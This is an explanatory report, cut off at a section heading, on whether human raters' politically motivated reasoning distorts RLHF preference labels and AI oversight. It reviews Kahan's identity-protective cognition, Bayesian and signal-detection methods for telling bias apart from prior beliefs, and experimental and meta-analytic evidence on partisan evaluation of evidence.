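# Does identity-protective reasoning corrupt human feedback and oversight on politically charged tasks?

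## What would it mean for a rater's politics to corrupt feedback?

Companies train AI chatbots partly by paying people, called raters, to compare a model's answers and choose the better one. They then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones chosen. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People also check AI systems by auditing them, flagging harmful outputs and, in some proposed schemes, judging arguments between two models. Some of what they read is political. A well-known line of work in psychology holds that people tend to judge politically charged evidence in whatever way protects their standing in their own group. This report calls that identity-protective reasoning, though psychologists mostly call it identity-protective cognition. If raters reason this way on the job, their labels could pass the tendency on to the model. Whether that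 would amount to corruption depends on what the rater is judging and what the developer wants the label for.

### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text by training on a huge body of writing, and it picks up the biases of that writing. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers rely heavily on RLHF for this, though they disclose little about how they do it.

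*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the procedure into four steps. Suppose a user asks whether banning concealed handguns lowers crime. The model writes two answers, and a rater marks one as better by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. That mark is a preference label. Developers ask for a comparison rather than a score because people find comparing easier and often do it more reliably, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If several raters saw the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on the labels, so that it scores chosen answers higher than rejected ones and can also score answers no rater has seen. Last, the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that score well, while keeping it from moving too far from its starting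 point. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the preference labels directly, but the rater's choice matters just as much in them.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that all this rests on three assumptions: that each rater has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling the raters recovers the true signal when they disagree. A political lean that many raters share threatens the third assumption most directly, because averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions.

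Developers sometimes use AI judges instead of people for the comparisons. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build their training data, describes a growing reliance on these judges, which are cheaper and less variable than people. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model ranks answers by applying a written list of principles. But people write the principles and decide whether the AI judge is any good. As Shi, Christ and colleagues write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement".

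Raters' judgement is far from perfect even when politics isn't involved. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items that resemble real oversight work, such as spotting a deceptive model or an unsafe plan. Committees of three unassisted raters, voting by plurality, got 62.5% of the items right, while an AI model alone got 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the items, the people were right and the model was wrong, which is a decent reason to keep human raters. Any errors caused by a rater's politics would add to the errors raters already make.

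The hardest cases are those where the model knows more than the person supervising it. A rater may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will run. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise work they could not judge well unaided. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the shared idea as reducing a hard problem to easier ones that people can judge reliably. A rater might get help from another AI model, or might watch two models argue for opposite answers and pick the winner, but a person still gives a verdict somewhere in the procedure. Current schemes assume that one human can judge each small piece clearly and correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) doubts this, because some of the pieces will themselves be questions of judgement on which experts differ, such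 as how much a given experiment should count as evidence. A long argument about the minimum wage could easily come down to how much weight one study deserves, which is exactly the kind of judgement that identity-protective reasoning would be expected to distort.

### Why anyone would reason this way

Identity-protective reasoning is one form of motivated reasoning, the wider class in which a wish to reach some conclusion steers the thinking, whatever the source of the wish. Here the wish is to stay in good standing with one's group. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, gives a fairly exact account of where the distortion enters. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

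odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Take a study whose result is four times as probable if a handgun ban cuts crime as if it does not. A reader who started at even odds should finish at 4 to 1, whichever party they vote for. An identity-protective reader finishes at 4 to 1 when the result suits their party. When it does not, they find some flaw in the study, treat the ratio as close to 1 and stay roughly where they were. The reader's politics have got into the likelihood ratio, which ought to depend only on the evidence. (In confirmation bias, by contrast, it is the reader's earlier belief that gets in.)

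In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues (2013) propose that identity-protective reasoning comes from individual incentives. An ordinary citizen who is wrong about climate change suffers no harm from the mistake, because one person's vote, purchases and conversation have too little effect to change the climate or the policy. But breaking with their friends on the subject could lose them their peers' trust, their good name in the community, or even work. So it makes sense for each person individually to read the evidence in the way that keeps them in good standing with their group. This takes no scientific training, since they only need to know what their group thinks. When everybody does this at once, the public is slow to agree on facts that it needs for its own protection.

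Kahan and colleagues also say that the conditions for identity-protective reasoning are rare, because people's answers to a factual question must first come to signal membership in a group, and this happens with very few questions. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, or over the health risk of radiation from mobile phones. Most of what a rater sees in a day (code, recipes, cover letters) should not trigger this reasoning at all, which limits the worry for AI feedback.

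The argument about personal consequences applies less obviously to raters. A rater's friends will normally never see the labels, so a label against the party line should not hurt the rater's standing. The argument then needs an extra premise, that people bring to paid work a habit they formed in public life. On the other hand, a wrong label has no consequences for the rater either, unless the developer checks. Kahan leaves room for raters to keep the habit or to drop it. People are also earners and professionals, and in those roles, where mistakes about facts would frustrate their aims, they may switch to a more truth-seeking way of reading evidence. The theory doesn't establish whether rating chatbot answers for an hourly wage is enough of a job to prompt that switch.

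### Facts, quality and values

RLHF was developed in areas where nobody could write down what a good answer was. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) opens its chapter on preferences with the question of how to decide which of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. There is no answer key, so the rater's preference has to stand in for correctness. But the rater makes the same click for a poem, a claim about crime statistics and an opinion about abortion. "Corruption" should mean that loyalty to a group has pulled the label away from what it was meant to track, and these items differ in whether there is anything to track.

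Feedback on a checkable factual claim can be right or wrong. Kahan and colleagues showed people a table of results from a fictional study of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Read properly, the numbers supported one conclusion. If a rater had to choose between two AI summaries of such a table, only one of which read it correctly, the right choice would be the same for a Democrat and a Republican. If raters miss the correct summary more often when it goes against their own side, and nothing else explains the difference, then politics has corrupted their feedback by making some of their labels wrong.

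Judgements of quality are less clear-cut. Suppose a rater has two summaries of a parliamentary debate on immigration and must mark the fairer one. Anyone can check some aspects of fairness, such as whether a summary misquotes a speaker or leaves out one side's main argument. But one rater may take "fair" to mean equal space for each side, while another takes it to mean space in proportion to the evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem with "helpful", which some raters read as informative, some as emotionally supportive and some as actionable. Raters who disagree for this reason have answered different questions, and the remedy is to write a clearer question. A rater cannot, however, defend switching standards to suit their own side, by asking for equal space when it has the weaker evidence and proportional space when it has the stronger. That would be corruption, though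 a single label would not reveal it.

Raters' party affiliation seems able to affect more subjective labels without affecting more factual ones. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), affiliation influenced how raters classified the subject of a social media comment, but had no detectable influence on whether they classified someone as vaccinated.

Raters also judge questions of value. Of two equally accurate answers on whether a state should restrict gun ownership, one might give more weight to personal liberty and the other to public safety. A rater who prefers the liberty answer has not made a mistake. Kahan and colleagues, who have documented partisan error extensively, say explicitly that settling the facts would not settle what to do, because citizens hold competing ideas of the public good. Calling a partisan split on this item "bias" requires knowing what the unbiased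 answer is, and it isn't clear that there is one, since the midpoint between two parties is also a political position.

Labels on value questions can still be defective. Some raters have no opinion but answer anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave effectively random replies. In their own analysis of RLHF data, dropping the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Labels from raters without an opinion are a poor record of anybody's values, but group loyalty need not be the cause. Value judgements also depend on facts, so a preference can contain an error, as when a rater favours the safety answer only because they misread the crime table.

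### When a partisan label is a vote

Whether a rater's politics has corrupted a label can depend on what the label is for, even when the item is the same. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, raters try to choose as the designers would. Under the evidence model, their judgements are evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, raters have a right to help decide how the system behaves, because they represent the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgements.

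Suppose a model writes a short case for cutting immigration. A rater who votes Democratic marks it harmful, and a rater who votes Republican marks it harmless. If the raters are extensions of the designers, their job is to apply the company's policy, and at least one of them has misapplied it. If their labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether texts like this one lead to attacks on immigrants, at least one of them is also wrong, though it may not be the same one. If the developer wants to learn how the public reacts to such texts, both labels are good data, and the disagreement is itself a finding. (A rater could still be wrong if asked how *most people* would react, by assuming that the rest of the country shares their party's views.) If the raters hold authority, both labels are votes. Someone could then object that the panel was unrepresentative or the count unfair, but could hardly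 object that the raters voted according to their politics.

Developers have used more than one of these approaches. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT, it said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it screened out applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Coyne counts this as extension. Anthropic's early work comes closer to evidence. It mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne complains that instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but were not told whether to judge by company policy, community opinion or their own conscience. Among labels collected this way, some partisan choices will be errors and others something like votes, and nobody can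 tell afterwards which are which. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a "hidden ballot" in the training objective, because training combines many people's choices into one policy even if nobody intended a vote.

Coyne advises splitting the work and matching each part to a role. Judging whether a medication dose is correct calls for evidence about facts, and judging whether a phrase is offensive calls for evidence about community standards. Coyne assigns political controversies to the authority role, including whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne grants that who won is a matter of fact, but holds that refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. It seems better to separate the factual question of who won, on which a partisan label can be false, from the question of whether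 a chatbot should volunteer the answer. The second question is about conduct, and the public might reasonably have a say in it. A rater who sees only two finished responses, one that names the winner and one that declines, has to answer both questions with a single choice.

The scheme is also hard to apply. Coyne rules out the evidence model where reasonable people persistently disagree *and* no independent standard settles the matter, but a developer looking at a column of labels can see only the disagreement. If Kahan is right, identity-protective reasoning produces lasting disagreement about questions that do have answers, so a developer who sorted items by how much raters disagree would end up settling some plain questions of fact by vote.

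The institute's researchers seem to keep the two problems apart for the same reason. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgement enters at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to monitoring deployed systems. They list biased and context-sensitive judgement separately from plural and contested values among five bottlenecks in that judgement. The other three are limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's expertise. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by some of the same people, makes the reasoning clearer. It separates the question of what the target of alignment is, given that values vary between people and cultures and change over time, from the question of what human feedback measures, given the known distortions in how people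 evaluate options. UK AISI's agenda stipulates, in discussing systematic human error, that a model's outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory. On this understanding, bias is a failure to hit a target, while contested values are a disagreement about where the target should be.

Misreading evidence and disagreeing over values can occur separately. Raters who read every table correctly would still disagree over liberty and safety, and raters with identical values could all misread the same table. They also call for opposite responses. A developer who finds biased labels on a factual item has good reason to correct or discard them, but doing the same on a value question silences one side. Preserving disagreement is respectful on a value question, but on a factual item it teaches the model that a falsehood is one of several acceptable views. A label on an answer about gun control may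 reflect both a misread table and a sincere attachment to liberty, but the developer sees only the rater's choice.

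## How can identity bias be told apart from different beliefs, values or plain ignorance?

Suppose a developer finds that raters who vote Democratic are much more likely than raters who vote Republican to accept the claim that banning concealed handguns lowers crime. The claim is factual, so some raters are wrong, but group loyalty is only one possible reason. The two groups may have started with different beliefs or learned to trust different experts. Some raters may be guessing because they can't understand the evidence. Others may have answered a different question, such as whether they would like a ban. Any of these would leave a gap between the parties without anybody protecting their standing in a group.

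### Honest raters can disagree, and even move apart

Bayes' rule multiplies a person's earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, or weight, of the evidence. Suppose three raters read the same study testing a claim about handgun bans, and its result is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Rater | Odds before | Weight given to the study | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
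| Ann | 9:1 | 4 | 36:1 | 97% |
| Bill | 1:9 | 4 | 4:9 | 31% |
| Carol | 1:9 | 1 | 1:9 | 10% |

Ann and Bill end up 66 points apart, but neither is biased, because they gave the study the same weight. Each multiplied their odds that the claim is true by four. Carol started where Bill did, but accepting the study would bring her into conflict with her friends, so she found some flaw in it and gave it no weight. Only Carol reasoned badly, but if the developer asks all three whether the claim is true, she and Bill both say no, so their labels are identical.

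The parties can also move further apart without bias. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, imagines three Democrats and three Republicans reading a study that supports human-caused climate change. All six agree on how strong the evidence is, but two of the Republicans had read the study before and rightly don't count it twice. Before this reading, two Democrats and one Republican thought the claim more likely true than not. Afterwards, all three Democrats do but still only one Republican, so the gap between the parties doubles from one person to two. Similarly, a rater who has read forty answers about gun control this month may have little left to learn from another.

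### Switching which side the evidence favours

On Kahan's definition, Carol differs from Bill in that the weight she gives a study depends on whether it suits her group. The obvious test, which researchers call outcome switching, is to hold the evidence fixed, change which side it favours, and see whether the weight changes.

In one experiment Kahan describes, people read about a highly credentialed scientist and said whether they considered the person an expert on an issue such as global warming. Half learned that the scientist thought the risk was high, and half that it was low. The credentials stayed the same, but people tended to see an expert when the scientist agreed with their own cultural group. In another experiment, people watched a film of protesters accused of harassing passers-by. Some believed the protesters were opponents of abortion, and others believed they were gay-rights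 advocates. Viewers with opposing outlooks disagreed about what had physically happened, and which viewers saw misconduct depended on who they thought was protesting. Raters make a similar judgment when they decide whether a post describes violence.

Researchers can't isolate identity bias by giving each side a different piece of unwelcome evidence. In a blog post, *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*, Kahan points out that if liberals read that nuclear power is safe and conservatives read that the climate is warming, nobody knows whether the two texts were equally strong. If one group changes its views less, its text may have been weaker.

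### The trouble with prior beliefs

Outcome-switching experiments reverse a study's conclusion to change whether it suits the reader's party, but this usually also changes whether it agrees with what the reader already believed. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that this often undermines the inference that readers have a political motive. They make the same objection to experiments that attribute one text to different parties. A Democrat who trusts a Democratic source more might be loyal, or might sincerely think that Democrats are usually right about the topic.

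Prior beliefs alone can make a person judge the same study very differently depending on its result. Suppose Ann thinks any given study is equally likely to be sound, and so get the right answer, or worthless, and so be right only half the time. She is 90% sure that handgun bans lower crime. If a study reports that they do, she should put the chance that it is sound at 64%. If the same study, with the same methods, reports that bans raise crime, she should put it at 17%. In an outcome-switching experiment this gap would look like a large partisan bias, even though Ann isn't protecting any group identity.

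But on these assumptions, Ann and Bill should each multiply their odds by three in favour of whatever the study reported, even though they disagree about how sound it is. The experimenter's choice of question therefore matters, because prior beliefs can legitimately affect how people rate the quality of the evidence. Asking how probable they think the claim is, before and after seeing the evidence, comes closer to the likelihood ratio that Kahan's definition is about.

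Kahan is well aware of confirmation bias. His answer is that it is easy to confuse with identity-protective reasoning, because identity shapes both a person's earlier beliefs and the weight they give to new evidence. He therefore looks for cases where the two explanations predict different things. People who had no opinion about nanotechnology still divided along political lines once they read about its risks. In another experiment, people who favoured free markets found evidence of climate change stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological fix that might make emission limits unnecessary. People suspicious of markets found it weaker than they did after reading about the need for stricter limits. It's hard to see why this should happen if people were only protecting their existing beliefs about the climate. (Tappin and colleagues could still ask what else the reading changed.)

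Some evidence also supports the critics. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) varied how much people deliberated, and found that deliberation brought their verdicts on new arguments closer to their own earlier beliefs about the climate, whichever party they supported. Deliberation also seemed to make people rely more on their party, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for those earlier beliefs. On the other hand, PsyPost reported a study by Tappin and others in which Trump and Clinton supporters saw new polls. They changed their beliefs most when the polls pointed to the result they *wanted*, and there was little sign that they favoured polls pointing to the result they *expected*.

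### Evidence that should move nobody

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) avoids most of this problem by giving people messages from which an unbiased reasoner would learn nothing. Participants answered a factual question, for instance about crime under President Obama, with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true answer was above or below their number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants estimated how likely it was that the source was the reliable one. Their number already reflected whatever they had read or believed beforehand, and they thought the truth was equally likely to be on either side of it, so neither message gave them any reason to trust the source more.

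Thaler writes the possible bias as one extra term in Bayes' rule, which in logarithms becomes

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × motive,

where the motive is how much more attractive one conclusion is than the other, and φ is how far the person gives in to it. Here the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If people's trust in the source still changes with the direction of the message, the last term is the natural suspect.

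In Thaler's experiment with about 1,000 Americans, participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger for stronger partisans. Thaler found it again a year later in a new sample. This is the clearest answer to the objection that prior beliefs explain the bias. It doesn't show that the motive was loyalty to a group, though, since a person can want a conclusion to be true because of their values. Participants also favoured messages that flattered their own performance.

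Raters don't normally read messages built around their own best guess. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, designed a test for ordinary political information, based on the order in which people receive it. A rational person who has seen two pieces of information should end up with the same belief whichever came first. If party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, learning which party backs a ballot proposition should affect their beliefs more when it comes before the arguments than after.

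Little and Nunnari found no such effect in their first experiment. The timing of when people learned of party endorsements made no difference, although the endorsements moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable argument did, which might well be mistaken for bias. In their second experiment, people had to argue for or against a proposition. Support for it was about 7% higher among those arguing for it than among those arguing against it when people learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12% higher when they knew their side beforehand. Most raters evaluate rather than argue, so the first experiment seems the better guide to ordinary rating work. But both experiments concern policies rather than checkable claims, and a null result about endorsements doesn't exclude the kind of bias that Thaler measured.

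### Motivation to reason, without motivated reasoning

Kahan also used skill with numbers to rule out ignorance. In his best-known experiment, people who were good with numbers split along party lines over a table of gun-control data more sharply than people who were bad with them. Kahan argued that if partisan errors came from not understanding science, the gap between the parties should shrink as skill increases.

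Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, go through Kahan's own explanation of this result step by step. The table is designed so that a quick glance suggests the wrong answer. When the right answer suits a participant's party, the wrong answer is unwelcome, so the participant feels threatened and does the arithmetic, and the more numerate get it right. When the right answer is unwelcome to participants, the glance suggests an answer they like, and nearly everyone accepts it without doing the arithmetic.

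In this explanation, nobody gives evidence less weight than it deserves. People do the arithmetic when they dislike their first impression, and they do it correctly if they can. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that this is motivation to reason but not motivated reasoning, at least as Kahan defines it. They also notice that the explanation is incomplete. Numerate people do the arithmetic for neutral tables, where nothing threatens them, so the absence of a threat can't fully explain why they skip it when they like the first impression. Perhaps these people are afraid of what they would find, but that would be a motive for *not* reasoning, which is also different from motivated reasoning.

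The greater division among numerate people, even if it is real, no longer favours Kahan's identity-protection account over its rivals. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre doubt that it is real, because several replications have failed to find it. People of all abilities still tend to read such tables better when the right answer suits their side, and *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) put the difference at 9.3 percentage points across several topics. But this gap could have another cause, since people who cannot read the table may simply fall back on what they already believed. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre claim only that this result doesn't establish motivated reasoning, not that they have shown it to be absent.

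The label is wrong either way, but how a developer should fix it depends on the cause. A rater who stops thinking too early might do better if the task made everyone finish the calculation, whereas Carol could finish it and still find a reason to ignore the result.

### Separating ignorance from leaning

Signal detection theory, which researchers have used to study how people judge true and false news, offers a way to separate not knowing from leaning one way. It needs two figures. The hit rate is the share of true claims that a rater calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false claims that the rater calls true. Discrimination, written d′, and response bias, written c, are then

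d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A higher d′ means the rater is better at telling true from false. A negative c means the rater leans towards "true", and a positive c means the rater leans towards "false".

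Imagine a rater who judges claims that would help their own side if true (welcome claims) and claims that would hurt it (unwelcome claims).

| Claims | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Unwelcome | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.29 |

The rater tells true claims from false ones equally well whether the claims are welcome or unwelcome, but leans towards believing the welcome ones and disbelieving the unwelcome ones. With equal numbers of true and false claims in each group, the rater is right 70% of the time on both, so a developer who compared only accuracy would see nothing wrong. A merely ignorant rater would have a d′ (the ability to tell true from false) near zero, and there would be no reason for their c (the lean towards believing or disbelieving) to depend on whom a claim helps.

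Prior beliefs could still explain the figures in the table. In the standard model, a rater would produce exactly those figures if they sincerely thought that 58% of the welcome claims and 42% of the unwelcome ones were true, and only wanted to be right as often as possible.

*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) used this approach on 760 American partisans. Each judged 32 headlines. Half were true, and both the true and the false ones were split evenly between Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning. Giving people only six seconds per headline cut their accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. It made them worse at telling true headlines from false ones but did not detectably change their general tendency to call headlines false, and they were still influenced by whether a headline suited their politics. If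 hurried raters behave in the same way, giving them more time would make them more accurate without making them less partisan.

### A scale for measuring the lean

Stolp, Finn and colleagues published a short test for this purpose, the Ideological Bias Expression scale, in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (September 2026). People mark 20 factual claims about climate and energy or about migration and security as true or false. The correct answer suits the German left for some claims and the right for others. For example, it suits the right to accept the true claim that an electric car takes more energy to produce than a petrol or diesel one, and to reject the false claim that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year. A claim is congruent for a person when its *correct answer* suits that person's side, so congruent claims include unwelcome falsehoods as well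 as welcome truths.

The measure of bias, b′, compares how often people get the two sets right:

b′ = z(share correct where the right benefits) − z(share correct where the left benefits)

Stolp and colleagues designed b′ to measure an advantage for one political side, whereas an ordinary criterion measure such as c measures a preference for one response. A positive b′ means a right-wing lean and a negative one a left-wing lean. If the rater in the last table is right-wing, getting 80% of the congruent items correct and 60% of the others gives them a b′ of 0.59. Their c over the whole test is zero because the two leanings cancel out. Somebody who marked every claim true would have an extreme c but a b′ of zero, as long as each set contained as many true claims as false ones.

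The researchers tested the scale on two samples of Germans, 446 people in July 2024 and 1,359 that December. People further to the right did better on items whose answers suited the right, and people further to the left did better on items whose answers suited the left, even after the researchers adjusted for item difficulty and each person's general accuracy. Those who leaned one way on climate tended to lean the same way on migration, but the correlation was moderate (0.35). Education was essentially unrelated to the strength of the bias.

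In the second sample, party identification, age and sex together explained 28.5% of the variation in b′. Adding political values, such as concern about immigration or the environment, raised this to 46.9%. When the researchers entered the values first, party added only two percentage points. Germany has many parties, so values and party loyalty are easier to tell apart there than in the United States. Much of what looks like loyalty to a party may be attachment to a cause. That attachment is still a bias if it makes people get facts wrong, but Kahan's explanation would then have to be about groups that share values rather than parties.

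Stolp and colleagues kept items partly because political orientation predicted who got them right, so the scale can't show how common such items are in public debate or in a rater's queue. Zero is also not a safe baseline for measuring bias. The second sample's average b′ on migration was 0.50, which they describe as a right-leaning bias. But in the first sample, which had a similar average, people got about 76% of the right-friendly migration items correct and 52% of the left-friendly ones, and the left-friendly ones may just have been harder. Comparing left-wing and right-wing people on the same items is safer than drawing strong conclusions from the average.

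The test also doesn't measure what people knew beforehand. Someone who has read only one side's newspapers may know that side's favourite facts and none of the other's, and would get a high score because of that ignorance. Stolp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the mechanism.

### Running the test on a company's own raters

A team with its own raters could combine these methods. It would start by writing claims that can be checked against official statistics or settled research, half of them true and half false. Within each half, equal numbers would help the left and the right if true. People outside the team should check which side each claim helps and how hard it is. The team would also include some politically neutral claims of similar difficulty, to measure how well raters do on those. It could then put the claims in pairs of model answers, one accurate and one not,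 so that the test resembles the raters' actual job.

For some items, the team should give half the raters a study that favours one side and the other half the same study with its conclusion reversed. It should also ask raters how probable they think the underlying claims are, ideally days before they see the study. Kahan criticises a 1979 experiment on the death penalty for asking people's opinions immediately before showing them contrary evidence, because they may have felt obliged to stand by what they had just said.

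Sultan and colleagues' regression is a good model for the analysis. It predicts whether a rater will call a claim true from whether the claim is true, whether it suits the rater's politics, and the interaction of the two. The first term estimates how well raters tell true claims from false ones, the second estimates their political lean, and the third estimates whether they are worse at telling true from false on one side's claims. The team should run the regression with and without the raters' prior beliefs. If the lean disappears when priors are included, different beliefs are enough to explain it. If the lean remains, motivated reasoning becomes more plausible, though a rough measure of prior belief could also leave some lean unexplained. Since group loyalty may have shaped the priors, the estimate that includes them could also understate identity bias. A few questions like Thaler's would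 provide a separate check.

These methods will not identify which individual raters are biased. If a rater judges ten congruent and ten incongruent items, with true success rates of 80% and 60%, the gap is 20 points, but its standard error is also about 20 points. For the average gap across 200 such raters, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, or somewhat more once the team allows for differences between items. Stolp and colleagues' scale has the same limitation. Its reliability for b′ is 0.65, which is respectable for research but too low for deciding whom to dismiss.

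Even without an answer key, the team can look for double standards. It might show half of its raters a summary of a parliamentary debate that gives the conservatives twice as much space as the liberals, and show the other half the same summary with the parties swapped. If conservative raters call the summary fair only when their own side gets the extra space, they seem to be changing the standard to suit themselves. They might reply that the conservatives did have more to say. That would be harder to believe if the debate were invented, because no rater would already have an opinion about who made the better case.

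## How much does political identity change judgements of fact and evidence?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people's judgements change when a political item is altered to favour the other side. Most participants have been students and online volunteers rather than paid raters. On average, the switch seems to change between 10 and 20 judgements in every hundred, but the effect varies a lot between experiments and is almost zero in some.

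### Two classic experiments

Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 experiment on the death penalty is the usual starting point. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The researchers varied which research method went with which conclusion, so that neither conclusion had the better method on average.

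The students rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other one −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. (Opponents didn't much admire the study that agreed with them. They just disliked it less.)

This result has held up well. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online with 118 people, using the same format and questions. Supporters rated the welcome study 3.2 points above the unwelcome one, compared with 3.1 in the original. The gap for opponents was 2.8 points, compared with 1.8 in the original.

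Lord, Ross and Lepper's more famous claim, that reading mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart, has not held up. They relied on the students' own reports of how their opinions had changed. None of the later researchers who measured opinions before and after found polarisation. The original experiment also had no control group, since every student read the same mixture. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different mixtures, both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence they had read. Among people with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about as much.

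People can call a study poor and still learn something from it. Unfortunately, a developer who asks raters which answer is better sees only their ratings, not what they believe.

Judging the protest film is closer to another job that raters do, deciding whether behaviour breaks a rule. In *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012), viewers played jurors in a lawsuit that the protesters had brought against the police for breaking up their demonstration. They decided whether the protesters had threatened, intimidated or blocked passers-by, in the sense meant by a particular law. The supposed anti-abortion protest took place outside a clinic. The supposed gay-rights protest was against the "Don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay soldiers and took place outside a military recruitment centre.

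Kahan explains in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project that the team could not find stock footage that would pass for both kinds of protest, because the protesters look so different. They instead edited scenes from a confrontation between an anti-gay church and its opponents, and tested the video on judges and lawyers to check that viewers would believe either story.

Among viewers whom the researchers classed as hierarchical communitarians (roughly, social conservatives), 39% saw the protesters block pedestrians at the abortion clinic and 74% saw it at the recruitment centre. Among egalitarian individualists (roughly, social liberals), the figures were 76% and 45%. Changing what the protest was said to be about therefore changed about a third of the judgements about a physical event. But only 200 people took part, so each percentage comes from a few dozen people at most. Nobody seems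 to have published a direct replication.

### The average over 51 experiments

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants. Each experiment used practically identical material and varied either which side the outcome favoured or which side the material was attributed to. The average bias, measured as a correlation, was r = 0.245 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.28), where 0 would mean that the political slant made no difference to people's judgements.

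Both classic experiments are above this average, with an r of 0.64 for the death-penalty experiment and 0.37 for the protest experiment. A later protest experiment, by Crawford and Xhambazi (2015), has an r of 0.25. Across all 51 experiments, r ranges from 0.001 to 0.70. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect in another experiment of this sort would usually fall between 0.003 and 0.49, which ranges from almost no bias to severe bias. They tested whether factors such as the topic, the kind of participant and whether the information was scientific explained the differences, and none had a significant effect. A developer therefore can't tell from this evidence how much bias to expect in its own rating task.

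The average may also be somewhat too high. It was 0.27 in the 42 published experiments but only 0.14 in the nine unpublished ones, which suggests that the published literature exaggerates the effect. However, nine experiments is not many, and Ditto and colleagues found no sign of a problem when they ran a standard test for missing small studies.

Prior beliefs could also explain some of the effect. In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) raise this objection, among others, to the meta-analysis, and Tappin and colleagues raise it to such experiments. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto (2019) replies that the meta-analysis left out experiments that only asked for people's general opinions afterwards, and kept those in which people judged the information itself, such as the quality of a study. He argues that Bayes' rule does not justify judging the quality of evidence by whether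 one agrees with it.

This argument doesn't quite work, because Ann was unsure whether the study was sound and could reasonably treat its conclusion as a clue. Ditto has a better argument from cases where nobody should need such a clue. In one experiment, people judged whether a mark on a ballot paper was a valid vote, and in another, how wrong a dirty campaign trick was. It's hard to think of an honest reason why the same mark should be valid for one candidate and invalid for the other. But in the team's own data, the ballot experiment has an r of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero with 100 participants, and the campaign trick experiment has an r of 0.19. So the effects in the cases where prior beliefs are the least plausible excuse range from almost nothing to 0.37, the figure for the protest film.

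Ditto also reports asking 401 Americans whether results like these show bias, and more than 90% said yes. That seems a good reason to use "bias" in its everyday sense, but it doesn't show what a rational person would do.

### Whether left and right are equally biased

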